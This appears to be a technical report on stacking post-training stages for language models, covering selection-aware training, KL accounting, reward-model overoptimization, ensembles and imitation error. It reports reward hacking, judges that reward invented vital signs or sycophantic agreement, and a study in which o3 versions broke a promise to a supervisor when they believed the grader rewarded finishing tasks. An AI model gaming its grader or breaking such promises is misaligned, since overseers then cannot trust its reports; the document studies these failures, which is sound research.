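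### Training a model for later selection

Nakano and colleagues suggested adapting reinforcement learning to the best-of-n selection that follows it, and several groups have since done so. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this selection-aware training with best-of-n distillation, because the former still uses best-of-n and adjusts the model to work well with it.

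Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward of one answer. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) describes the general alternative of maximizing the average usefulness of a set of k answers. For best-of-k, the usefulness of a set is its highest reward. If answers either pass or fail, the average usefulness is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes.

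An answer that passes with probability p gives best-of-n a success rate of 1 − (1−p)ⁿ. Its slope, n(1−p)ⁿ⁻¹, is the benefit of a small increase in p. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, multiply each reinforcement learning update by this slope. For n = 16, the weights are:

| Pass rate of one answer | Pass rate of best-of-16 | Weight on further training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 13.8 |
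| 20% | 97% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.0005 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning would give all three questions a weight of 1. The new weights concentrate training on the hard questions, with best-of-n selection used to handle the easy ones.

For rewards on a continuous scale, the weight is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is an answer's rank among the model's own answers. This is also the density ratio of best-of-n at rank u. Training therefore reinforces each answer in proportion to how strongly selection will favor it. Because both stages favor the same answers, the cross-term should be positive.

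The method improved results when the best of n answers was selected, but it often made single answers worse. Ousherovitch and Tewari used the supervised version of their method, with n = 64, to fine-tune a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model solved 67.6% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, but the share solved in one attempt fell from 15.8% to 13.5%. With reinforcement learning and n = 16, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 35.8% to 40.0%.

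They also trained a model to generate proteins with a target property that depended on an input protein. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model averaged a reward of 7.26 for one sample and 8.89 for the best of 32. When trained for best-of-8, it averaged 5.67 and 9.94, because it learned to produce a wider range of candidates.

Bagirov and colleagues optimize max@k, the expected highest reward among k answers. They draw eight answers per problem and consider every possible group of k. To compute an answer's new reward, they add up the best score in each group that contains it, then divide by the total number of groups. A weak answer still gets some reward for sharing a group with a strong one, but the strongest answers get the most.

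After training with one selection-aware method, the best of 128 CodeContests solutions passed 71.8% of the tests on average, compared with 71.0% for the original model and 70.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. On MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, the figure was 71.0%, compared with 61.9% for the original model. A single CodeContests solution passed 37.0% of the tests after selection-aware training, compared with 40.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Four other selection-aware methods in the same comparison all scored below the original model on the best of 128 CodeContests solutions.

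### InfAlign step by step

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary KL-regularized reinforcement learning and change only the reward. They prove that for any procedure applied when the model is used, training this way on some transformed reward gives the best policy for that procedure. The best policy is the one that maximizes the win rate after the procedure, minus a penalty on the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model.

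The practical method has three steps:

1. **Calibrate.** For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the starting model. Replace the raw reward of any new answer with its rank u, the share of those 100 answers that it beats.
2. **Transform.** Replace u with a function suited to the later selection. For best-of-4 this is e^(10u), which equals about 148 at the median and 22,026 at the top.
3. **Train.** Run reinforcement learning on the transformed reward with the usual KL penalty. At the exact optimum, an answer at rank u has a density ratio proportional to exp(β·e^(10u)).

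The steep function barely distinguishes poor answers from middling ones, because selection will discard both. Training therefore keeps most of the range of answer quality and adds probability only near the top.

The reward e^(10u) can be compared with ln u, which underlies best-of-n distillation and is nearly optimal for single answers. We calculated for this report how each reward changes the probability of an answer at the lower quartile, with the penalties set so that best-of-4 does equally well in both cases. The answer keeps 55% of its original probability after training on e^(10u) and 0.5% after training on ln u. The low-ranked answers that remain do little harm to the result, because best-of-4 selects an answer only if it beats three others.

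In experiments with Google's PaLM-2 models, judged by a larger model, the method raised best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summarization over the best competing method. To prepare a model for attackers who sample many answers and keep the most harmful one, Balashankar and colleagues used the reward −e^(−10u) instead. This reward rises steeply among the lowest-ranked answers and is almost flat among the rest, so training concentrates on making the worst answers rarer. It raised win rates by up to 5% when the most harmful answer was selected.

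### Whether the total departure rises or falls

Balashankar and colleagues report the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model, before selection. Their formulas also allow a calculation of the total. Let f(u) be the density ratio after training, and F(u) the share of the trained model's answers that rank below u. After best-of-n, the density ratio at rank u is n·f(u)·F(u)ⁿ⁻¹. Averaging its logarithm over the selected answers gives

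total KL = ln n − (n−1)/n + E_selected[ln f(u)].

The first two terms give the figure for best-of-n alone. The last term is an average over the selected answers, which come disproportionately from the ranks that training favored.

The table applies this to best-of-4, assuming continuous scores and exact optima. The selection-aware column uses the reward e^(10u), with β set so that β·e¹⁰ = 3. The win rate is measured against the best of four answers from the starting model.

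| | ln u, same training KL | ln u, same win rate | Selection-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL after training | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Win rate after best-of-4 | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Sum of the two stage KL figures | 1.08 | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Actual KL after best-of-4 | 1.58 | 2.23 | 2.26 |
| Largest density ratio after best-of-4 | 12 | 24 | 44 |

At the same win rate, the selection-aware reward produces less than half the KL divergence of the ordinary reward after training. But the total KL divergence after selection is about the same, and the largest density ratio is nearly twice as high. A harm confined to the very top of the ranking could become 44 times as likely as in the starting model, compared with 24 times under the ordinary reward. Taylor's guarantee depends on this ratio, so it is weaker for the selection-aware model.

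Switching to the selection-aware reward while keeping the same KL limit on training increases both measures. The total rises from 1.58 to 2.26 nats, although the stage figures still sum to 1.08 nats. The cross-term accounts for more than half of the new total.

The effect of selection-aware training can differ from question to question. In the pass-or-fail example, reinforcement learning and best-of-16 together give a KL divergence of 1.61 nats from the starting model, compared with 1.44 for selection alone. If selection-aware training barely changed the model's answers to that question, it would lower the total slightly. For a question that the starting model passes 1% of the time, best-of-16 alone gives a divergence of 0.27 nats. If training first raises the pass rate to 10%, best-of-16 passes 81% of the time and the total divergence is 3.27 nats. This is a large gain if the check is sound,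 but answers that exploit a flaw in the check would produce the same figures.

These calculations are the only evidence on the total, because none of the three studies measured the KL divergence of the selected answers from the starting model or from human demonstrators. Bagirov and colleagues' KL penalty doesn't limit the total, because they measure it from the policy's previous state, which changes as training proceeds. Until someone measures the total, developers can't assume that a KL limit chosen for ordinary training gives the same protection in selection-aware training.

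## Using one reward model at several stages

Two pipelines can end equally far from D and do very different amounts of harm, depending on which reward models their stages use. If every stage uses the same reward model, each one favors the answers that this model overrates, so its mistakes build up. This happens less when the stages use reward models with unrelated mistakes, because an answer that one model overrates usually gets an ordinary score from the next. Nakano and colleagues found that combining best-of-n with reinforcement learning helped little in WebGPT, and they suspected that shared errors were the reason.

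### Shared and independent errors

A Gaussian model, worked out for this report, shows the size of the effect. Suppose an answer's score is V + X, where V is its true value and X is the scorer's error. Under D, V and X are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. An exponential tilt of strength β has the exponent βV + βX, so it raises the means of V and X by β each, with a KL divergence of β² from D.

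If a second tilt of strength β uses the same scorer as the first, the exponents add up to 2βV + 2βX₁, where X₁ is that scorer's error. If it uses a different scorer whose error X₂ is independent of X₁, they add up to 2βV + βX₁ + βX₂.

| | Same scorer twice | Two scorers with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in true value | 2β | 2β |
| Rise in each scorer's average error | 2β | β |
| Sum of the two stage KL figures | 2β² | 2β² |
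| Total KL from D | 4β² | 3β² |

Using two scorers instead of one leaves the gain in true value and the KL at each stage unchanged. The cross-term is smaller but doesn't vanish, because both scores track V and so have a correlation of 0.5.

The difference in harm can be much larger than the difference in KL. Suppose β = 1 and the harmful answers are the one in a million that the first scorer overrates most. Using that scorer twice raises their share to 0.3%, while switching to the second scorer raises it to only 0.009%. The answers that the second scorer overrates most also reach 0.009%, but the two groups together are still only about one-seventeenth of 0.3%.

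Using two scorers also gives a larger gain for the same total KL. At K nats, the gain is √K with one scorer and 1.15√K with two, and it would be 1.41√K with a scorer that made no errors. In practice, different reward models share some of their errors. If the errors have correlation c, each error rises by (1 + c)β and the total KL is (3 + c)β². Two models trained on the same ratings may therefore behave almost like one.

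### When true value falls

In this model, an answer with score s has an average true value of s/2, so stronger selection always raises average true value, although half of the rise in score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general version of this result. They point out that it can't be the whole explanation, because true reward fell in their experiments.

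True value can stop rising if the errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ax) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) prove that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no gain in true value. Their construction raises the probability of an error above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average error, but the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

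For example, suppose errors exceed x with probability x⁻³ when x is large. A policy that produces an error above one million once in 100,000 answers raises the average error by at least 10, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. If errors were Gaussian with variance 1, the same increase would require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

Filters and quantilizers fail in a related way. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs that score above a threshold. If scoring errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the outputs kept returns to the original average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then most likely comes from an extreme scoring error on an ordinary answer. If the errors are light-tailed and slightly stronger conditions hold, the average rises without limit, provided true value has no maximum.

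A second filter with independent heavy-tailed errors only delays the failure. In the x⁻³ example, the probability that errors alone push an answer past a threshold of t is about t⁻³ for one filter and t⁻⁶ for both. As t grows, the probability that a Gaussian true value exceeds t still becomes far smaller than t⁻⁶.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails. Scores from Starling, a seven-billion-parameter model, were roughly Gaussian on 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. In a search for token sequences with unusually high scores, the best one scored 1.9 above average but was extremely improbable under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in reward at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The search wasn't exhaustive, and other rewards may have heavier tails, as trading profits are known to.

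Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that true reward fell in the earlier experiments because error and true value were not independent. An example made up for this report shows how this dependence can make true reward fall. Suppose 0.1% of the staff's answers are confident but invented. Their true value averages 3 below that of other answers, but the first scorer overrates them by 8, so their scores average 5 higher. Everything else is as in the Gaussian model, and there are two stages, each a tilt of strength 0.75.

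| | Share of invented answers | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Under D | 0.1% | 0.00 |
| After stage 1 | 4.1% | 0.63 |
| After stage 2 with the same scorer | 64% | −0.43 |
| After stage 2 with a scorer that doesn't overrate them | 0.4% | 1.49 |

The pipeline looks successful after stage 1. Repeating that stage makes the answers worse than the staff's, but adding an equally strong stage with a different scorer instead more than doubles the gain from stage 1.

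### How overoptimization grows with KL

To measure such falls without paying human raters, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the gold score:

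- Best-of-n: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Here we use these formulas to roughly estimate what happens if a developer stops at the peak and a later stage then uses the same reward model. A second equal tilt quadruples the KL divergence and so doubles d. Under the reinforcement learning formula, this loses 39% of the peak gain, whatever the values of a and b. If best-of-n peaks at n = 60, applying best-of-60 twice is equivalent to best-of-3,600, which loses 27% of the peak gain.

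Pipelines that mix methods are harder to predict. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to optimize or overoptimize to the same degree, and Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two. So even a correct total KL for a pipeline of both methods isn't enough to determine how close the system is to the point where true reward falls. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score.

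A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It acted like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. More comparisons gave better gold scores, but the researchers found no clean formula for the effect of data.

### How the number of comparisons limits the gain

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give such a formula in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}. The smaller term limits the gain, so beyond some point a larger KL budget can't help without more data.

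Their model has a large set of possible responses whose true rewards are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random share p of the responses admissible. A developer sees M comparisons between pairs of responses, then chooses a policy. For any such policy,

gain ≤ σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof combines two limits. The limit from K uses the same variational inequality that bounded the total KL of two stages. Applied to t times the reward, it bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for every t > 0, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K). The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM compared responses that suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many Gaussians gives the limit.

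The paper also constructs a case that comes close to the bound. The procedure takes about √(2M) responses, compares every pair and chooses the top-ranked response in a random subset whose size depends on K. When K and the number of relevant comparisons are large, the gain is within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. The same scaling holds if raters sometimes prefer the worse response.

The upper bound on the gain rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If all 300,000 comparisons in a dataset are relevant to every prompt (p = 1), KL beyond 13.3 nats can't raise the bound. Ten times as many comparisons move that limit to 15.6 nats and raise the bound by only 8%. If a response suits only one prompt in a thousand, the limit with 300,000 comparisons is just 6.4 nats.

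Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300 pairs per prompt. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They found the highest true reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy, then repeated the test with an exponential tilt instead.

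With accurate labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward across the ten proxies in each setting. With noisy labels, which differed from the accurate ones in about a third of cases, it explained about 95% to 96%. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The evidence for √log M over log M is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted better when labels were accurate.

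These fits test how the peak depends on M, but not the full formula in M and K. The researchers did not train any policy by reinforcement learning, since the tilt only reweighted existing responses. The theorem gives an upper limit, which does not show how far true reward falls when a developer keeps optimizing a faulty proxy.

### One ceiling for the whole pipeline

The upper bound holds however the developer uses the comparisons, so it applies to the whole pipeline. If the developer trains one reward model for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n on the same M comparisons, the bound applies to the two stages combined, and K in the formula is their total KL, including cross-terms. Because of the cross-terms, two tilts of 4 nats each with the same Gaussian score total 16 nats, which is more than the 13.3 nats that 300,000 comparisons could support.

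A second, equally large set of comparisons raises the ceiling by at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats. The bigger benefit may be that a reward model trained on the second set makes different mistakes from the first. The theorem also assumes that the developer chooses which pairs to compare without knowing their rewards, so it doesn't cover fresh ratings of an improved policy's answers, like those in Wolf and colleagues' later rounds. They might do better.

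K must also be measured from a base distribution chosen without knowledge of the rewards, which rules out filtered demonstrations. If true value is Gaussian, a perfect filter that keeps the better half raises the average by 0.80σ. A developer who measured K from the filtered distribution would record that gain at K = 0, where the gain should be zero by the theorem. When a strict filter comes first, the correction adds ln(1/a) to K, where a is the fraction kept, so the running example has used 4.83 nats, not 4.14. The filter's decisions also carry information about which answers are good, so a full count of the data would include them along with the comparisons.

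D isn't strictly reward-blind, because the staff were trying to write good answers, but the limit from K still holds if true values are roughly Gaussian around D's average. Aouad and colleagues used an instruction-tuned model as the base in their experiments, so their K leaves out whatever distance its earlier training stages added.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data, varying only the random seed. They compared three ways to combine the scores, which were taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

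With best-of-n selection and 25% of the labels wrong, ensembles raised final performance by about 75% over a single reward model. Using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing disagreement among its members prevented overoptimization up to n = 12,500, but averaging the scores did not. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, and its performance fell.

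These rules also apply when a pipeline uses a different reward model at each stage. Tilting by one score and then by another at equal strength is the same as tilting once by their average at twice that strength, so it protects only as much as averaging does. Two filters with the same fixed pass mark act like the lowest-score rule, because an answer survives only if the lower of its two scores reaches the mark.

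No way of combining reward models' scores can remove an error that all the models share. Taking the lowest score works only if at least one model doesn't overrate the answer, and models trained on the same data may all overrate it. In the Gaussian model, if half of each reward model's error variance is shared, averaging five scores lowers the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.5. An ensemble trained on the same M comparisons also can't raise the ceiling set by those comparisons.

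### Stopping best-of-n before the peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) give a method for choosing how strongly to select at the last stage. They prove that if the true reward is bounded, the average true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, a developer can find the peak from a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards. Their method, HedgeTune, ranks the answers by proxy score and solves for the n at which the average true reward stops rising.

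The method can also tune two gentler forms of selection. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and returns the best. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the exponential tilt with the same average score, so it can approximate KL-regularized reinforcement learning without training a model. In one test where the proxy misjudged only the top 5% of answers, tuned soft best-of-n still achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

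The method needs some true rewards, and it tunes a single stage from a fixed starting model. An example calculated here shows how changing the starting model can make the tuning wrong. Suppose an answer's true value equals its rank under the scorer, from 0 to 1, except in the top 5%, where the scorer is wrong and the true value is 0. A single answer averages 0.45. Best-of-n selection does best at n = 4, averaging 0.62. If the developer then trains the model to imitate its own best-of-4 answers and leaves n at 4, the combined effect is best-of-16, and the average falls to 0.39, which is worse than no selection. The developer therefore has to recalibrate after every change to an earlier stage.

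*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) proves a more favorable result under a similar condition. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate, and a regularized version doesn't get worse as n grows, but both guarantees depend on how often the reward model misjudges pairs of answers from the model that writes the drafts. If earlier training has made some answers up to ten times as likely, some pairs can be up to a hundred times as likely. A 1% error rate on the original model's pairs then puts no limit on the error rate for the new model's pairs.

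### Choosing which outputs to label

A few expert labels can correct a scorer before optimization, provided that they cover the answers it overrates. Samples from the current model may include almost none of these. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, bound the resulting loss, measured on the KL-regularized objective with the true reward, by

(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error.

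The coverage factor is the largest density ratio between any policy that optimization might plausibly produce and the distribution from which the developer draws outputs to label. Like Taylor's guarantee, it depends on the worst case. The researchers minimize it by weighting each output by the highest probability that any plausible policy would assign to it, and they call the resulting distribution the envelope. In practice, a developer can sample from the policy optimized against the uncorrected scorer and keep a larger share of its rarer outputs than of its common ones.

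The method was tested on a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. Because the automated judge rewarded completeness, it overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model used eight labeled notes to revise the judge's rubric.

| Notes used to correct the judge | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
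| Eight from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Eight from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

In a second test, a judge rewarded agreement with a user who believed a wrong answer. The original model was wrong 3.1% of the time, and optimizing against the judge raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on the model's own samples, the error rate was still above 33%. With 256 envelope labels, it fell to 2.1%.

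The theory assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's score and that training reaches an exact tilt. A developer usually can't check the first assumption. The clinical test used a language model in place of physicians. The envelope covers only one round of optimization. If best-of-16 selection follows, it can make some answers another 16 times as common, so the labels need to cover the output of the whole pipeline.

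### When the policy aims at its grader

Reinforcement learning can also change how a policy responds to being scored. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what they believe a grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with those preferences swapped. If the model mainly follows the grader, the first copy should put finishing tasks ahead of honesty, and the second should do the opposite.

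The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
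|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second honesty test showed the same pattern. The tendency to follow the grader on neutral choices of coding style also rose on average during training. The rise was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

The arithmetic for combining stages treats a policy's answers to a prompt as a fixed distribution that later stages reweight. This remains correct for any given prompt, so best-of-16 still can't make an answer more than 16 times as likely. But the distribution may depend on what the policy believes about its grader. If a prompt hints at which reward model will choose among the drafts, a policy that tailors its answers to its grader could write all 16 to suit that model, including its mistakes. Using a second reward model with independent errors would then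 be a weaker safeguard, even if the policy had never trained against it. KL measured on prompts without the hint would not show the change.

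## When the trained model differs from the distribution the filter defines

In the running example, the filter that keeps the better half of the staff's answers defines an exact distribution. A model trained on samples from that distribution only approximates it. Later stages select among the model's answers, so they can amplify its errors.

### Imitation error as a hidden stage

Let F be the filtered distribution, M the model that imitates it and P the distribution of the deployed system. The earlier split of the total KL divergence between two stages also works with M in the middle:

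KL(P‖D) = KL(P‖M) + E_P[ln(M/D)].

Developers can measure the first term if they can compute the probability each model gives to an answer. The second term is harder to measure because D is the behavior of people. For an answer that passes a strict filter, ln(M/D) equals the filter's ln(1/a) plus ln(M/F), the imitator's error, which the earlier formulas assumed was zero.

The trained model's error acts as an extra, unplanned stage. Suppose the filter removes every answer with a certain harm, but the model learned from web text before it saw the staff's answers and still produces the harm once in ten million answers. The quantilizer and best-of-16 can raise that rate 160-fold, to 0.0016%. If the model had imitated the filtered answers exactly, the rate would have stayed at zero.

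An imitator can look almost perfect in training and still cause most of the departure from D. In an example worked here, with no filter, the staff write a certain kind of answer once in 100 million times and the model writes it once in 100. All other answers keep their relative frequencies. The KL divergence of the staff from the model is only 0.01 nats. If the scorer ranks that kind of answer first and can't separate the rest, best-of-16 returns it 15% of the time. The system is then 0.27 nats from the model but 2.32 nats from the staff. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it is under the model, yet this kind of answer is now about 15 million times as likely as under D.

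Imitation training does little to correct such an error. It minimizes the divergence of the demonstrators from the model, which barely penalizes the model for giving 1% of its probability to answers the demonstrators never write. The hidden term depends on those answers. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes that demonstrations let a developer evaluate this divergence but not the reverse, which would require access to the demonstrators' policy.

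A teacher that is itself a model can supply the missing probabilities. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) studies when a student can learn to have a low KL divergence from such a teacher. One of its guarantees covers a student that learns from the teacher's outputs and the probability of each action in them, assuming that no candidate student makes any sequence of actions more than e^B times as likely as the teacher does. The student's divergence is then at most a multiple of B times the lowest that any candidate could achieve, plus an error that shrinks as the data grow. But this assumption is itself a cap on the density ratio, so a developer who could verify it would have Taylor's guarantee for the imitation stage before training began.

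Liu and colleagues also show that some common training objectives can pick the wrong student even with access to all of the teacher's probabilities. These objectives test each candidate in situations that earlier versions of the student reached. A good candidate may do badly in situations it would almost never reach itself, and so lose to a much worse candidate.

Imitators can also be too narrow. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) show that plain cloning can give zero probability to actions the demonstrators sometimes take, if a small dataset happens to omit them. Reinforcement learning that starts from such a clone may never try those actions. They instead train the model on everything the demonstrators might plausibly do, given the data, which widens its behavior where data are thin. On robot tasks, this made later reinforcement learning more effective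 without lowering the model's initial performance.

The remedy is a problem for anyone relying on closeness to D, because it can make rare actions much more likely. Suppose there are 20 possible actions and the demonstrators visited a state ten times. With a uniform prior, an action they never took there has an average posterior probability of 1/30. If the demonstrators would actually take it once in a million times, an imitator that used this average would take it about 33,000 times as often, even before any optimization for reward.

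### Quantilizers built by cloning

Carey's 2019 experiments show how imitation error can affect a quantilizer. Each quantilizer was a neural network trained to imitate the top demonstrations. The last column of the table was calculated for this report.

| Game | Recorded demonstrations | Proxy reward | What the pure optimizer did | Demonstrations in the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and ignored the finish line | 9 |
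| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 38 |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 4 |

Carey names two sources of error that could undermine the theory. The quantilizer has a sample of demonstrations rather than the distribution they came from, and the trained network only approximates the top fraction of that sample. The first problem is severe with four games of pinball, because a network that copied them perfectly would replay each one a quarter of the time, while people would almost never repeat any of them exactly.

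The second problem probably shows up in the Video Pinball results. An exact quantilizer's average proxy reward can't fall as q shrinks. The clones' proxy reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but it had no clear trend in Video Pinball. This may be why quantilizing did no better than imitation in Video Pinball, the one game where Taylor's guarantee should have applied.

In Hopper, the human players could set each joint to −1, 0 or 1. The cloned networks predicted a probability for each setting, and Carey applied the average setting, weighted by those probabilities. A clone could therefore use a setting of 0.3, which no player could have chosen, so its density ratio to D was infinite. Yet Hopper was the only game where quantilizing clearly beat imitation, although Carey writes in the abstract that quantilizing outperforms the baselines on these tasks. Hopper also had the most demonstrations,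 but the games differ in too many ways to attribute the result to the amount of data alone.

### What a filter keeps on hard prompts

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, gives exact counts for a filter on a language model's own outputs. The study compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B-Base. In each problem, the model had to take a range of integers, apply several steps, such as keeping the even numbers and squaring them, and report one number, which a program checked.

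For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Chaudhry drew 192 answers to each of 100 prompts and trained the model on the correct ones. One set of prompts mixed three difficulty levels, based on how often the model succeeded before training. The shares and ratios below are this report's calculations from the published counts. The base distribution is the model's output before this fine-tuning.

| Prompts in the mixed set | Answers sampled | Answers kept | Share kept | Nominal density ratio |
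|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 19,200 | 7,961 | 41% | 2.4 |
| 66 easy and medium | 12,672 | 7,366 | 58% | 1.7 |
| 34 hard | 6,528 | 595 | 9% | 11 |

The cap calculated from the overall acceptance rate is 2.4, but the filter is more than four times as strong on hard prompts, and it must be stronger still on some of them. A prompt with one correct answer in 192 has a nominal ratio of 192. Five of the 100 prompts had no correct answers, so the filter defines no distribution for them. The trained model's behavior on those five depends on how it generalizes from the others.

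Chaudhry also removed exact duplicates, so the shares kept may understate how often the model was right. Deduplication changes the target distribution too. If 100 of the 192 answers to a prompt are correct, and 60 of those are identical while the other 40 are all different, deduplication leaves 41. The repeated answer falls from 31% of the original samples to 2.4% of the training set, while every other correct answer becomes 4.7 times as common. Using the pass rate alone, we would calculate that every correct answer becomes 1.9 times as common. Dividing 192 by the 41 answers kept gives the correct maximum increase, but the filter no longer raises every accepted answer by the same factor. Duplicates are probably rare here, since correct answers typically ran to hundreds of tokens.

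If training reproduced the filtered distribution exactly, the model would always pass the check on prompts with at least one correct answer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement (2026)* analyzes this case and describes it as cautious. Training on successes is equivalent here to improving the policy within a limit on chi-squared divergence, which weighs large density ratios heavily. The method sets this limit automatically. For a strict filter, the chi-squared divergence is 1/a − 1, or about 1.4 at the overall rate and 10 on the hard prompts.

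### Equal data without equal optimization

GRPO used the same prompts and check as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On the mixed and easy sets, it also sampled the same number of answers, 19,200, over 300 training steps. A third, "curated" set contained the 73 mixed prompts on which the model had sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Chaudhry ran each method with three random seeds on each set. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning was tuned with 27 trial runs, while GRPO used a single published recipe, so poor tuning of the weaker method probably doesn't explain the gap.

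The table gives accuracy on 300 new problems. Greedy accuracy is measured by always choosing the most probable next token, and sampled accuracy by drawing answers at random.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% |
| Rejection sampling, easy prompts | 65.9% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling, mixed prompts | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| Rejection sampling, curated prompts | 66.9% | 51.2% |
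| GRPO, easy prompts | 74.3% | 70.1% |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 78.8% | 77.1% |
| GRPO, curated prompts | 77.8% | 76.3% |

GRPO led by 8 to 11 percentage points in greedy accuracy on every set. Most of its gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard problems. The original model solved 29% of these, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. On a separate set of longer problems, GRPO's answers hit the length limit too often for a firm comparison.

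These accuracies imply a minimum KL divergence, calculated here by sorting answers into correct and incorrect. Raising sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 54.4% requires at least 0.03 nats on average, and raising it to 77.1% requires at least 0.25. A model that always passed would need at least 0.86. Chaudhry did not report the actual divergences, which could be much larger because answers can change in ways that don't affect correctness. But on new problems, rejection-sampling fine-tuning moved accuracy only a small part of the way toward always passing the filter. Even that gain may not reflect better reasoning, since a control model rewarded merely for stating a final answer reached a sampled accuracy of 60.3%.

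Several differences between the methods can explain why the same data and check produced different amounts of optimization. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains the model only on correct answers, in proportion to how often the original model produced them. Hard prompts made up 34% of the mixed set but supplied only 7.5% of its training examples, so the model had the least data to learn from on the prompts where the filter was strongest.

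GRPO draws eight answers per prompt and compares them with each other, so it learns from failures as well as successes. It ignores any group in which all eight succeed or all eight fail. On the mixed prompts, the share of such groups rose from under 30% early in training to over 60% at the end, as the model mastered more prompts. GRPO also samples from the latest version of the model at every step, so as a hard prompt's success rate rises, later batches contain more successes to learn from.

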